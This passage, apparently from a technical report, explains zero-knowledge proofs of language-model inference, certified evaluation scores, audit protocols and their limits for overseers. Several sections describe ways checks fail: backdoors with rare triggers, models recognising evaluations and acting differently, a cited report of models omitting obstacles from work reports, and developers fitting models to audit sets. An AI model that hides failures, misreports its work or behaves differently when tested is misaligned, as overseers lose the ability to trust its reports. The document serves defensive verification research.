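2. The developer answers requests as usual and stores the prompts and replies.
3. Later, separate hardware recomputes a batch of stored requests and records every matrix product, rounding and other operation.
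4. The prover turns these records into one proof per request.
5. The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the output. It needs neither a GPU nor the weights.

The first step uses a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the data as a polynomial and lists its values at more points than are needed to determine the polynomial. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so changing a single weight changes a large part of the list. The verifier can therefore catch a change by checking a few random positions.

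Each batch of proofs opens some of these positions, and the random numbers that mask the weights protect only a limited number of openings. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, puts the limit at 688,127 batches. With 24 requests in a batch, one commitment lasts for about 16.5 million requests, so a service with a million requests a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days.

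The proofs hide the weights and the values inside the calculation but not the model's architecture, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an article about Anthropic's technical report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article also notes that when answers are proved afterwards, a user may act on a reply altered by an attacker before the proof is ready, and any secrets leaked through the reply are already exposed.

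### Checking a matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1992, reduces a claim about a matrix product to a claim about a few numbers. Sable and zkLLM both use it. FlashProve belongs to a broader family called interactive oracle proofs, which also rely on testing polynomials at random points.

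Suppose the inputs form a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights form a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses the first to blend the rows and the second to blend the columns. Blending two things with a number r means adding (1 − r) times the first to r times the second. With r = 2, the rows of C blend to (67, 78). Blending those two entries with r = 3 gives −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100.

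We can do the same to A and B. Blending the rows of A with 2 gives (5, 6), and blending the columns of B with 3 gives (8, 10). If C is correct, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must also equal 100, and it does.

A verifier that did all this itself would have to read A and B in full. In the sumcheck protocol, the prover instead sends a polynomial that runs through both terms of the sum:

g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t².

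g(0) is the first term, 40, and g(1) is the second, 60. The verifier checks that they add up to 100, then picks a random t, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144. It now needs only one number from A, 5 + 4 = 9, and one from B, 8 + 2 × 4 = 16. Their product is 144, so the verifier accepts.

The prover sends the 16 along with a proof that it follows from the committed weights. The 9 describes the input to this layer, which is the output of the previous layer, so it becomes the next claim to check. The verifier works backwards in this way until it reaches the prompt.

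If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the blended value of C would have been 106. The prover would need a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 40 + 18t + 8t². At t = 4 this gives 240 instead of 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so with about 2⁶⁴ possible values of t, the false polynomial has almost no chance of passing.

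For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the protocol takes 12 rounds, and each round halves the number of terms in the sum. Multiplying the matrices directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the verifier checks 12 short polynomials.

These polynomials leak information about the weights, because their coefficients depend on them. A zero-knowledge version adds random masks to the polynomials. Sable doesn't use masks, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are public.

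### Rounding and curved functions

Between matrix products, a network rounds numbers and applies functions that are not sums and products. FlashProve and Sable both replace the original model with one that uses only whole numbers and handle these steps with tables.

Suppose the whole-number model divides 50 by 8 and rounds down, giving 6 with a remainder of 2. The prover shows that 50 = 8 × 6 + 2 and that the remainder is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 7. A false answer of 7 would need a remainder of −6, which is not in the table. For a curved function such as the exponential, a separate table lists every possible rounded input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in that table.

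Checking billions of pairs one at a time would be slow. Sable uses a method called LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. Each pair becomes a number. If the table contains 3, 5 and 8, and the calculation used 5, 5 and 3, then for any Z

1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 3) = 1/(Z − 3) + 2/(Z − 5) + 0/(Z − 8).

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the calculation used that entry. If the calculation had used a 6, nothing on the right could cancel 1/(Z − 6), and a test at a random Z would almost certainly fail.

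Proof systems do arithmetic modulo a prime p, so p copies of any number add up to zero. This makes it easy to build a lookup check that a prover could pass by using a false entry exactly p times. Sable's p is about 2³¹, and a proof about 16,384 tokens needs several hundred times p lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰ and checks each group separately. Without the split, ordinary tests would be unlikely to find the flaw, because an honest prover never triggers it.

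### Why only active parameters count

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that many of its layers contain alternative sub-networks called experts. In each of these layers, a component called the router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and every token also passes through one shared expert. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion parameters.

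The prover has to prove only the multiplications that took place, so the unused experts add no work to this part of the proof. The commitment must still include all the experts, because otherwise the developer could make up the weights of the one it ran. The proof must also show that the router picked that expert, without revealing which one it was. According to Pogorelec, the prover loads the weights in segments from the host computer's memory, so it needs only a single 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of host memory.

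The saving is smaller when the text is long. Solberg proved 4,096 tokens with two models of similar total size. The proof took 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters for each token, and 84.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about a tenth of its parameters. This is partly because the work of attention, in which each token draws on the earlier ones, doesn't shrink with the number of active experts. At FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, attention is a small part of the work.

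### Speed, size and overhead

Proving one request of 1,024 tokens takes about 58 seconds on a single H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request, because the proofs share the work of opening the weight commitment. The main speed figure of about 110 tokens per second comes from this batch size. Batches of 64 reached 123 tokens per second, but Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that they were unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory.

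Each proof is 18.78 MB, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds on one. One H100 can prove about 9,300 requests a day. Those proofs would take up about 175 GB, and three processor threads could check them as fast as they arrived. An overseer can therefore check every proof it receives, while the developer does nearly all the computation.

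The overhead of 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time comes from a comparison with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on eight H100s. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM for a batch of 24, and about 94 times as much when vLLM ran at the highest load tested. The baseline is the time vLLM takes to read the same tokens in parallel. Writing a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token, so the overhead should be lower for a long reply.

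A service with a million requests a day would need about 108 H100s just to prove them all, even if every request fitted into 1,024 tokens. Most developers would probably prove only a random sample, as in the spot checks described earlier.

### Which tokens one proof covers

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token the model reads, including the prompt. By default, each proof checks only one output token. It proves that the committed whole-number model scores this token highest as the next token, given the preceding text. Always choosing the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding.

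FlashProve proves one output token every 9.3 seconds in a batch of 24. To prove a 500-token reply, the developer would need 500 proofs, each with one more token of the reply in the input than the last. The proofs would take about 78 minutes of GPU time and 9.4 GB of storage.

FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply with one proof. According to 凤凰网, this did not measurably change the proving time, which is plausible because the model does calculations for every position in the text anyway. The speed was about 39 tokens per second, counting only the reply tokens.

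However, Solberg points out that this option uses a looser test than greedy decoding. A token can pass even if it wasn't the model's first choice, which gives a dishonest developer some control over the reply. If two tokens would pass at each of 20 positions, for example, the developer could choose among about a million replies that would all verify.

FlashProve does not check random sampling, the way chat services usually pick tokens. It also accepts a reply that someone has cut short, because the beginning of a valid reply is also valid. If a model writes "The tests passed, except for the one that checks passwords," a developer could deliver only "The tests passed" with a valid proof. Sable prevents this by also proving the rule for when to stop, and it covers sampling by fixing the random numbers in the statement. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, likewise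 prove all the generated tokens.

### The model in the proof and the model in service

The looser test is necessary because the whole-number model only approximates the floating-point model that customers use. In Anthropic's tests on Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of Maverick ranked a different next token highest than the 16-bit original did at 6.8% of positions in one set and 9.4% in another. If the lower rate also held for chat replies and each position were independent, the two versions would produce the same 100-token greedy reply only about once in 1,100 tries.

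The two versions can differ in ways that matter to the reader. In an example from Anthropic, reproduced by 凤凰网, the floating-point model gives a cooking time of 7 minutes and the whole-number model gives 8. If a proof fails at this token, the user can't immediately tell whether someone tampered with the reply or the two versions produced different outputs.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) considers this a fundamental weakness. An honest developer will sometimes be unable to prove a genuine answer, and whether it can depends on hidden values in the calculation. Someone who collects enough of these failures learns something about the model, even if each proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. Song's alternative records the floating-point calculation and checks randomly chosen parts of it, within a margin for rounding. With its default settings, this method would accept an answer even if nearly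 half the calculation was wrong.

Customers might notice a small loss of quality if a developer served the whole-number model to everyone. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. Anthropic has not published results for Maverick on tests of this kind.

FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, is a bigger obstacle to practical use. Frontier models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a coding agent may read that many before it reports on its work.

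### How the cost fell

In 2024, zkLLM, which used a specialised protocol for language models, took 803 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. In 2025, Bing-Jyue Chen, Lilia Tang and Daniel Kang published ZKTorch, which translates many kinds of model into standard building blocks and merges the proofs for these blocks. It was up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that makes proofs about other proofs, so that the final proof stays the same size however large the model is.

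VerInf, an open-source system, then proved an inference by Llama 4 Maverick, the same model that Anthropic later used. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours, and checking the proof took even longer, 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores. The proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times the size of one from FlashProve.

The last column of this table is the proving time divided by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters, in billions, used for each token.

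| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time | Milliseconds per token and billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | A100 GPU | 2,048 | 803 s | 30 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | DGX Spark desktop computer | 1,000 | 14.3 h | about 3,200 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | H100 GPU | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |

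By this measure, FlashProve is about 54 times more efficient than zkLLM, though some of the difference comes from using a newer GPU and proving 24 requests together. VerInf looks far worse than zkLLM partly because it ran on a desktop computer. Its main advance was being able to handle such a large model. Sable's figure does not include the overhead of hiding the weights.

Attestable, an Israeli company, published its own results in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company declared the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs solved but labelled its measurements as alpha results. Attestable tested models including Google's Gemma 4 31B on a single H100, with a window of 16,000 tokens and whole-number matrix multiplication.

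Both companies used an H100, but their tasks were very different. Attestable's window is about 16 times as long as FlashProve's. Attention compares pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so a full window has about 250 times as many pairs. Gemma 4 31B also uses nearly twice as many parameters per token as Maverick, but Maverick has about 13 times as many parameters in total to commit to and load. A fair comparison would need both systems to prove the same model on the same text.

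In September 2026, experts still regarded such proofs as a matter for research. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that they had historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference. It cites a talk by Chen on how quickly the gap was closing, and calls real-time proofs for frontier models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". FlashProve appeared less than two months later and fits this judgement. It is fast enough to prove short samples of text from a very large model, but too slow to prove every reply as it appears. Constantin reports that Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

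### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and people may find it hard to audit the choices an AI system made in so much code. The team therefore wrote the protocol in Lean and used Lean to prove that it is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. An overseer can have a computer check these proofs instead of following the reasoning by hand.

FlashProve has a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++ for everyday use. The Lean verifier has been proven to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem, but the C++ verifier has not. The two gave the same result on every proof in the team's tests. This is good evidence that the C++ verifier works on ordinary proofs, but an attacker would look for an unusual proof on which the results differ. If a report is important enough, an overseer can guard against this by running the Lean verifier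 too.

The prover has no formal guarantee either. A mistake in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, so it poses little risk to the overseer. The risk to the developer is greater, because a faulty prover might fail to mask some of the weights. So far, the Lean proof of zero knowledge also covers only requests that the prover handles one at a time, but the speed of 110 tokens per second depends on batching.

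FlashProve also relies on the Fiat–Shamir method. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this method can let a cheater prove false statements in a standard kind of proof system, whichever hash function the system uses.

### A genuine statement can still be false

If a coding model finishes a task and writes "All the tests passed," a FlashProve proof can show that the committed model wrote this sentence in response to a particular prompt. It can't show whether the tests passed, because the model's weights don't contain that information.

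OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a model leaves a missing file out of its report, the developer can still prove that the model produced every word of that report. Customers who see "verified" next to the report may trust it more than they should.

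Knowing which model wrote a report is still useful, because the overseer then knows which test results apply. Suppose 20% of tasks run into an obstacle, and evaluators found that the committed model leaves out one obstacle in ten. Of its reports that mention no obstacle, about 2.4% leave one out. If the reports came instead from a cheaper model that leaves out half of the obstacles, the figure would be about 11%. A proof shows the overseer that the lower figure applies, as long as the model behaves in use as it did in the tests.

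An overseer could also use a proof to check that a developer had applied a remedy. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Because a FlashProve verifier sees the whole prompt, the overseer could confirm that it included such instructions, though not that they had worked in this case.

Agents depend heavily on information from outside the model. A model may accurately report that a testing program returned "no errors", but the developer could have altered that message before the model read it. The proof treats the message as part of the input. Song explicitly excludes from FlashProve-Next's guarantees both the truth of tool outputs and cases where a model deliberately cuts its reasoning short. To learn whether the file was missing, the overseer would need evidence from the computer where the agent worked, such as a signed log, or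 would have to rerun the task.

The same distinction applies to a developer's claims about its own efforts. Anthropic suggests that before releasing software, a developer could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it and found none. One H100 could prove that many tokens in about two and a half hours, if the work could be split into windows of 1,024 tokens. But the developer could run the search many times and submit only the runs that found nothing. To prevent this, the overseer could require the developer to register each search before it starts and report every result. Even then, the proofs would show only that the model had found no flaws, and the software could still have some.

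Anthropic also hopes such proofs could help enforce limits on the pace of AI development. Under these limits, a company might have to use its chips to serve existing models instead of training stronger ones. A proof can confirm that the company did a certain amount of inference. It cannot rule out that other chips were training a new model at the same time, so a regulator would also have to know how many chips the company has.

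## Certified test results for a secret model, and what they leave unproved

Knowing which model wrote a report helps an overseer only if the overseer also has reliable test results for that model. The developer usually runs the tests itself, so it could make up a score. In 2024, two groups of researchers showed how a developer could prove its test results while keeping the weights secret.

### From single answers to a certified score

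*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a certificate called a verifiable evaluation attestation. The developer produces it in four steps.

1. It translates the model into equations and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on a public test set and records every answer.
3. For each question, it proves that weights with this hash give the recorded answer.
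4. It combines the proofs into a package that supports a score.

The simplest package contains all the proofs and answers. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that they share the same weight hash, and compare the answers with the answer key. However, a rival could train an imitation on the published answers. To avoid this, the developer can reveal only the score to the overseer by proving one more statement, such as "I have a valid proof for each of these 1,000 questions, all with the same weight hash, and 912 of the answers match the key."

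The full package can be more useful to an overseer than the score alone. Suppose the 1,000 questions test face recognition, and 60 of the 88 errors are in the 200 pictures of women with darker skin. The model is then right on 70% of those pictures and 96.5% of the rest. An auditor could discover this from the full set of answers but not from the 91.2% score. An overseer that accepts bare scores has to think of such comparisons in advance and ask for a proof of each.

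Some scores are also hard to prove without publishing the model's answers. HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, tests a model's code by running it. A developer that wanted to hide the code would have to prove both that the model wrote it and what happened when it ran.

The certificate would be useless if the developer could earn it with one model and serve another. South and colleagues imagine a vendor that adjusts a model for safety, reports the results, and then serves the unadjusted version because it performs better. Customers can guard against this by challenging an answer, which requires the developer to prove that weights with the certified hash give that answer to that question. The proof can come long after the answer, so it doesn't slow down the service. But it shows only that the certified model can produce the answer, not that it did. A cheaper model that agrees with the certified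 one on 95% of questions would pass 95% of random challenges, and customers would need 59 challenges for a 95% chance of catching it.

South and colleagues tried their software, ezkl, on several small models. In this table, an output is one token for the language models and one result for the others. The proving key is a file that the developer needs to make proofs.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Proving key |
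|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network for handwritten digits | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image decoder | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

The computation needed to produce a proof depends more on the number of equations than on the number of parameters. nanoGPT has a quarter as many parameters as the image decoder but needs 9.4 million equations, compared with 2.0 million. The main obstacle to larger models was the size of the proving key, which the developer's computer has to hold in memory. Checking a proof took less than three seconds, even for nanoGPT.

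HumanEval has 164 tasks. If each solution were 100 tokens long, proving nanoGPT's answers one token after another would take about 528 days, though many computers could share the work. FlashProve takes 9.3 seconds to prove one output token from a model with 1.6 million times as many parameters, so the same number of tokens would take about 42 hours. Certified scores are therefore now practical even for a very large model, if the questions and answers are short.

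ezkl also adds something to the list of things an overseer has to trust. It relies on public parameters that people generate from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew all of these numbers could forge proofs. Many people therefore contribute in turn, and the parameters are safe as long as at least one of them destroys their secret.

### Audits of other properties

A developer can prove much more about a secret model than its score. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, which lets a user choose almost any function of the weights and the training data. The developer must first prove that the weights came from training on a committed dataset, which the next section explains. It then computes the function privately, publishes the result and proves that the result is correct.

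One of their audits checks whether a recommender system is suppressing an item, such as a post on a social network. The developer proves how the system scores this item and a random sample of others, which gives an estimate of the item's rank. The researchers tried this with a film recommender. Proving a sample of 600 cost $0.42 and guaranteed an error of at most 5 percentage points with 90% confidence. Reducing the maximum error to 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points.

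In another audit, the developer proves that no training image is too similar, by an agreed measure, to the copyright holder's picture. This cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training the film recommender twice to see how a change in its inputs affected its recommendations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the average financial audit of an S&P 500 company, which costs $13 million. But their models were tiny compared with a modern language model, and the cost rises with the size of the calculation.

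Each of these audits is only as reliable as the function it computes. If the similarity measure misses cropped pictures, a developer that trained on cropped copies can truthfully prove that it passed the audit.

### Passing one test set

An accuracy test has a similar weakness, because a developer can train its model on the published questions. South and colleagues point out that if the developer then serves customers that same model, it will pass every customer challenge even though the model is bad.

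Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give a precise definition of what is missing. Let h be the model, A the set of examples that the auditor uses, and t the highest error rate that the overseer will accept. The certification predicate f is

f(h, A) = 1 exactly when h is wrong on at most a share t of the examples in A.

The developer proves that f(h, A) = 1. But the overseer wants to know how the model will do on cases it hasn't seen. Let D be the source of these cases, for example all the claims that customers will send to an insurance company. Let S be a new test set that someone draws at random from D. The property the overseer wants is

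F(h) = 1 exactly when Pr[f(h, S) = 1] > p,

where p is a probability that the overseer chooses. If t is 5% and p is 0.9, the model has this property when more than 90% of new test sets would give an error rate of 5% or less. The proof establishes a fact about one list of examples, while F(h) = 1 is a claim about every list that D might produce.

A developer may have a strong reason to exploit the difference. In an example from Luck and colleagues, an insurance company uses a secret model to decide claims, and saves money when the model wrongly rejects one. If an auditor required 95% accuracy on a list of claims, the company would profit from a model that is accurate on that list and rejects valid claims everywhere else.

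In experiments, models certified at over 99% accuracy scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same source. Six of the nine published certification schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable. The statements proved were true, so the cryptography itself did not fail.

The security of most of these schemes depends on whether the developer has to commit to its model before it sees the test data. Three of the six vulnerable schemes don't specify this order, but their authors suggest using public test sets, which a developer could study in advance. A scheme that Daniel Kang and colleagues published in 2022 does require the developer to commit first. The developer commits to its model, the customer commits to a test set, and both put down a deposit. The customer then reveals the test set, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised.

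The other two schemes rely on data from actual customers. OATH checks fairness on the requests that customers send while the model is in use. FairProof gives each customer a separate certificate about how the model treats people similar to that customer. Even these three schemes prove results only for the examples they check, and Luck and colleagues note that the schemes' designers give no formal guarantee for the rest of D.

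### Commit first, then draw the test

Luck and colleagues repair the problem with a protocol they call commit-sample-prove.

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a new test set at random from D and sends it to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on this test set.

The order matters because the developer can no longer fit the model to the new examples. Those examples are independent of the fixed model, so the auditor can use ordinary sampling statistics, regardless of how the developer trained the model or whether the developer was honest.

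A random sample can still be unusually easy or hard, so the protocol allows a margin δ. The auditor passes a model whose error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. A model with a true error rate of t or less fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²), where n is the number of examples in the sample. The same bound applies to the probability that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes.

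For example, if t is 5%, δ is 2% and n is 10,000, the auditor passes models that get up to 7% of the sample wrong. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less passes at least 99.9% of the time, and one with a rate above 9% fails at least 99.9% of the time. A model in between may pass or fail. The certificate therefore supports the claim "at most 9% errors", even though the auditor was aiming for 5%. Reducing δ to 1% lowers the guarantee to 7% but takes 40,000 examples.

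Sampling is the weakest part of the certificate. The total chance of wrongly accepting a model is the soundness error of the proof plus the sampling error. Cryptographers can easily make the soundness error less than one in a trillion, but the sampling error in this example could be as high as one in 1,500. The overseer would therefore need a larger sample to reduce the total noticeably, since better cryptography would have almost no effect on it.

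Certifying fairness takes more data. Demographic parity compares how often a model approves people from two groups. The auditor certifies the model if the gap in the sample is at most t + 2δ, and the guarantee is that the true gap is at most t + 4δ. With δ at 2%, keeping both kinds of mistake below 1 in 1,000 takes about 10,400 people from the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of applicants, a simple random sample would need about 207,000 people. The auditor doesn't need to know the right decision for any of them, because the test only counts approvals.

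The repair makes the auditor responsible for finding a source of questions that resembles the model's future work, drawing from it honestly and having the right answers. A developer might reasonably worry that a hostile auditor would pick unusually hard questions. The auditor could address this by committing to a large pool of questions in advance and using public random numbers to select from it after the developer has committed to its model.

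### Why test sets wear out

The developer sees the questions in the second step, so the auditor can't reuse them for the developer's next model, which might have trained on them. Luck and colleagues suggest that the auditor instead keep collecting new data, audit continuously on customers' requests, or use secure multi-party computation, which lets the two sides compute the result without showing each other the questions or the weights.

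Even a hidden test set becomes less reliable with repeated use if the developer learns the results. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each one on the same 1,000 hidden questions. By luck alone, the best score will be about 83%. If the developer publishes only that score, it overstates the model's accuracy by about 3 points, even though nobody has seen the questions.

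If the developer commits to all 100 versions before it sees any results, the auditor can correct for this with a larger test set. About 12,400 questions are enough to estimate every version's accuracy to within 2 points with 99% confidence, compared with about 6,600 for a single version. This doesn't work if the developer uses each result to design the next version, because the later versions then depend on the questions. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that an auditor can reliably reuse a hidden test set more times by adding a little random noise to the results.

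Using fresh questions for every attempt solves the problem of dependence, but a developer can still keep trying until a bad model passes by luck. If a bad model passes with probability 1 in 1,500, a developer that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. The commitments hide the weights, so the auditor can't tell from them whether two attempts used nearly the same model. The auditor could limit the number of attempts, charge for each one, or publish the failures alongside the passes.

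### How many fresh tests an overseer needs

The number of examples depends on how precise the overseer wants to be. To estimate accuracy to within ε, with at most a probability α of being further off, it is enough to draw

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

fresh examples. This formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages that also gives the error rates in the protocol above. For an estimate within 2 points at 99% confidence, ε is 0.02 and α is 0.01, so n is 5.298/0.0008, or about 6,600. The formula is cautious, and a standard approximation gives about 4,150. Halving ε always takes four times as many examples.

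An overseer worried about rare disasters needs a different calculation. If a model fails on a share q of requests, the probability that n random tests all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that q is below one in a million, the overseer needs enough tests that this probability would be at most 5% if q were one in a million. That takes about 3 million tests with no failures.

The table uses FlashProve's time of 9.3 seconds per request and assumes that each test fits into one request and needs only one output token, as in a multiple-choice question.

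| What the overseer wants to know | Confidence | Fresh tests | Proving time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy to within 5 points | 90% | 600 | 1.5 hours |
| Accuracy to within 2 points | 99% | 6,600 | 17 hours |
| Accuracy to within 1 point | 99% | 26,500 | 2.9 days |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 clean | 7.7 hours |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 3 million clean | about 320 days |

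Finding 3 million new test cases and deciding whether the model failed on each is a bigger obstacle than computing, since a hundred H100s could do the longest job in just over three days. If a person took one minute per answer, the judging would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An overseer could use a second AI model as the judge, but would then have to show that this model almost never misses a failure.

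The developer could reduce the computation by proving only a random 1% of its answers. This works for estimating accuracy, but a developer hiding a single failure could replace that answer with a fabricated one and have a 99% chance of escaping detection.

To pass such a test reliably, a model must also fail far less often than the certified rate. A model with a true failure rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 58 million. An overseer that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million tests for the same guarantee. Even with a certified rate of one in a million, a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail about once a day.

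### What fresh samples miss

All these calculations assume that the model's future requests resemble random draws from D. That assumption fails when someone deliberately uses a rare trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains a particular code, which appears by chance in one of every trillion ordinary requests. A test with 3 million random requests has about a 3 in a million chance of including the code, but anyone who knows the code can use it whenever they like.

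Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test of its answers will find. An overseer can add to the tests requests from experts who try to make the model misbehave, and South and colleagues note that a certificate could include the results. The certificate would still not cover requests that only a cleverer attacker might think of.

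The guarantee weakens when the model starts receiving different requests, even if nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a model has passed the test with 3 million requests, and a new type of request then appears that D never produced. The model could fail on every request of the new type. If these make up only one request in a thousand, the overseer's bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. To rely on very low failure rates, an overseer would have to watch for new types of request and repeat the test when they appear.

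A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. South and colleagues call a vendor's swapping of models a "Volkswagen scenario", but Volkswagen's diesel cars ran the same software during and after their emissions tests. That software turned on the full pollution controls only when it recognised laboratory test conditions, so a check like a weight hash wouldn't have caught it. Similarly, a model with the certified weights could answer test questions more carefully than ordinary ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

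Taking more samples doesn't stop a model from recognizing tests, because every test question may share the features that reveal it as one. But an overseer could choose its test cases from requests that the model has already answered. The developer would commit to each request and answer as they occurred. The overseer would later use public random numbers to pick some of them, and the developer would prove that the certified weights had produced those answers. A judge would then decide whether the answers were acceptable. The model can't treat these cases differently, because nobody knows which ones will be picked until after it has answered them.

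Under this approach, customers would have to let someone read their requests, and the overseer would discover failures only after they had affected people. The results would also describe past requests, so the problem of changed conditions would remain. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, sampling for a fast stream of answers, and secure hardware where the overseer is willing to trust it. An overseer could combine the first two by requiring a full proof of the test before release and sampling answers afterwards.

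### A partial reply from interactive proofs

Some researchers have used interactive proofs to make claims about a whole distribution of cases, instead of a single test set. Suppose a developer reports that its model has an error rate of 12% and that no other model of the same type would do much better. The overseer can check the 12% with a few thousand fresh examples. Checking the second claim seems to require searching through all the other models of that type, which may take far more data.

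Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied this problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). Their verifier has some random examples of its own and questions a prover that it doesn't trust. They found that for one type of model, checking that a model is good takes far fewer examples than finding a good one from scratch. For another type, the verifier needs only random examples, but the prover needs the right answers to inputs of its own choice, which may be expensive to get. For a third type, checking takes almost as many examples as learning.

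These protocols avoid the gap between f and F because their soundness covers the source of the data, not only one list. But they apply to models much simpler than a language model, and a model with a low average error can still have rare triggers.

For some tasks, an overseer can remove the effect of a trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer and two colleagues, builds on a method called self-correction, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed around 1990. Suppose the right answer to an input x is 7x, in arithmetic where 100 is followed by 0, so 101 counts as 0. A customer who wants the answer for 20 picks a random number, say 50, adds it to 20, and asks the model about 70 and 50 instead. The right answers are 86 and 47, and the difference between them, 39, is the right answer for 20.

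Each of the two questions is random on its own, so the model is no more likely to be wrong about either than about any other random input. If tests show that it is wrong on at most 1% of random inputs, the customer's result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the model always answers 20 incorrectly. If the customer repeats this nine times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of a mistake falls below one in two million. The fresh samples measure only the average error, but self-correction uses that average to limit the chance of a mistake on every input, including those with a trigger.

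The method works because the right answers follow a simple algebraic rule that the customer knows. Answers to a request to summarise a contract or find a bug in a program follow no such rule, so nobody can replace the request with two random ones and work out the right answer from the replies.

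## Proving how a model was trained

Test results describe a finished model, but some rules depend on how the developer made it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which gives its developer extra duties. A US executive order, issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), point out that both rules rely on developers' own reports, because nobody has a technical way to check them.

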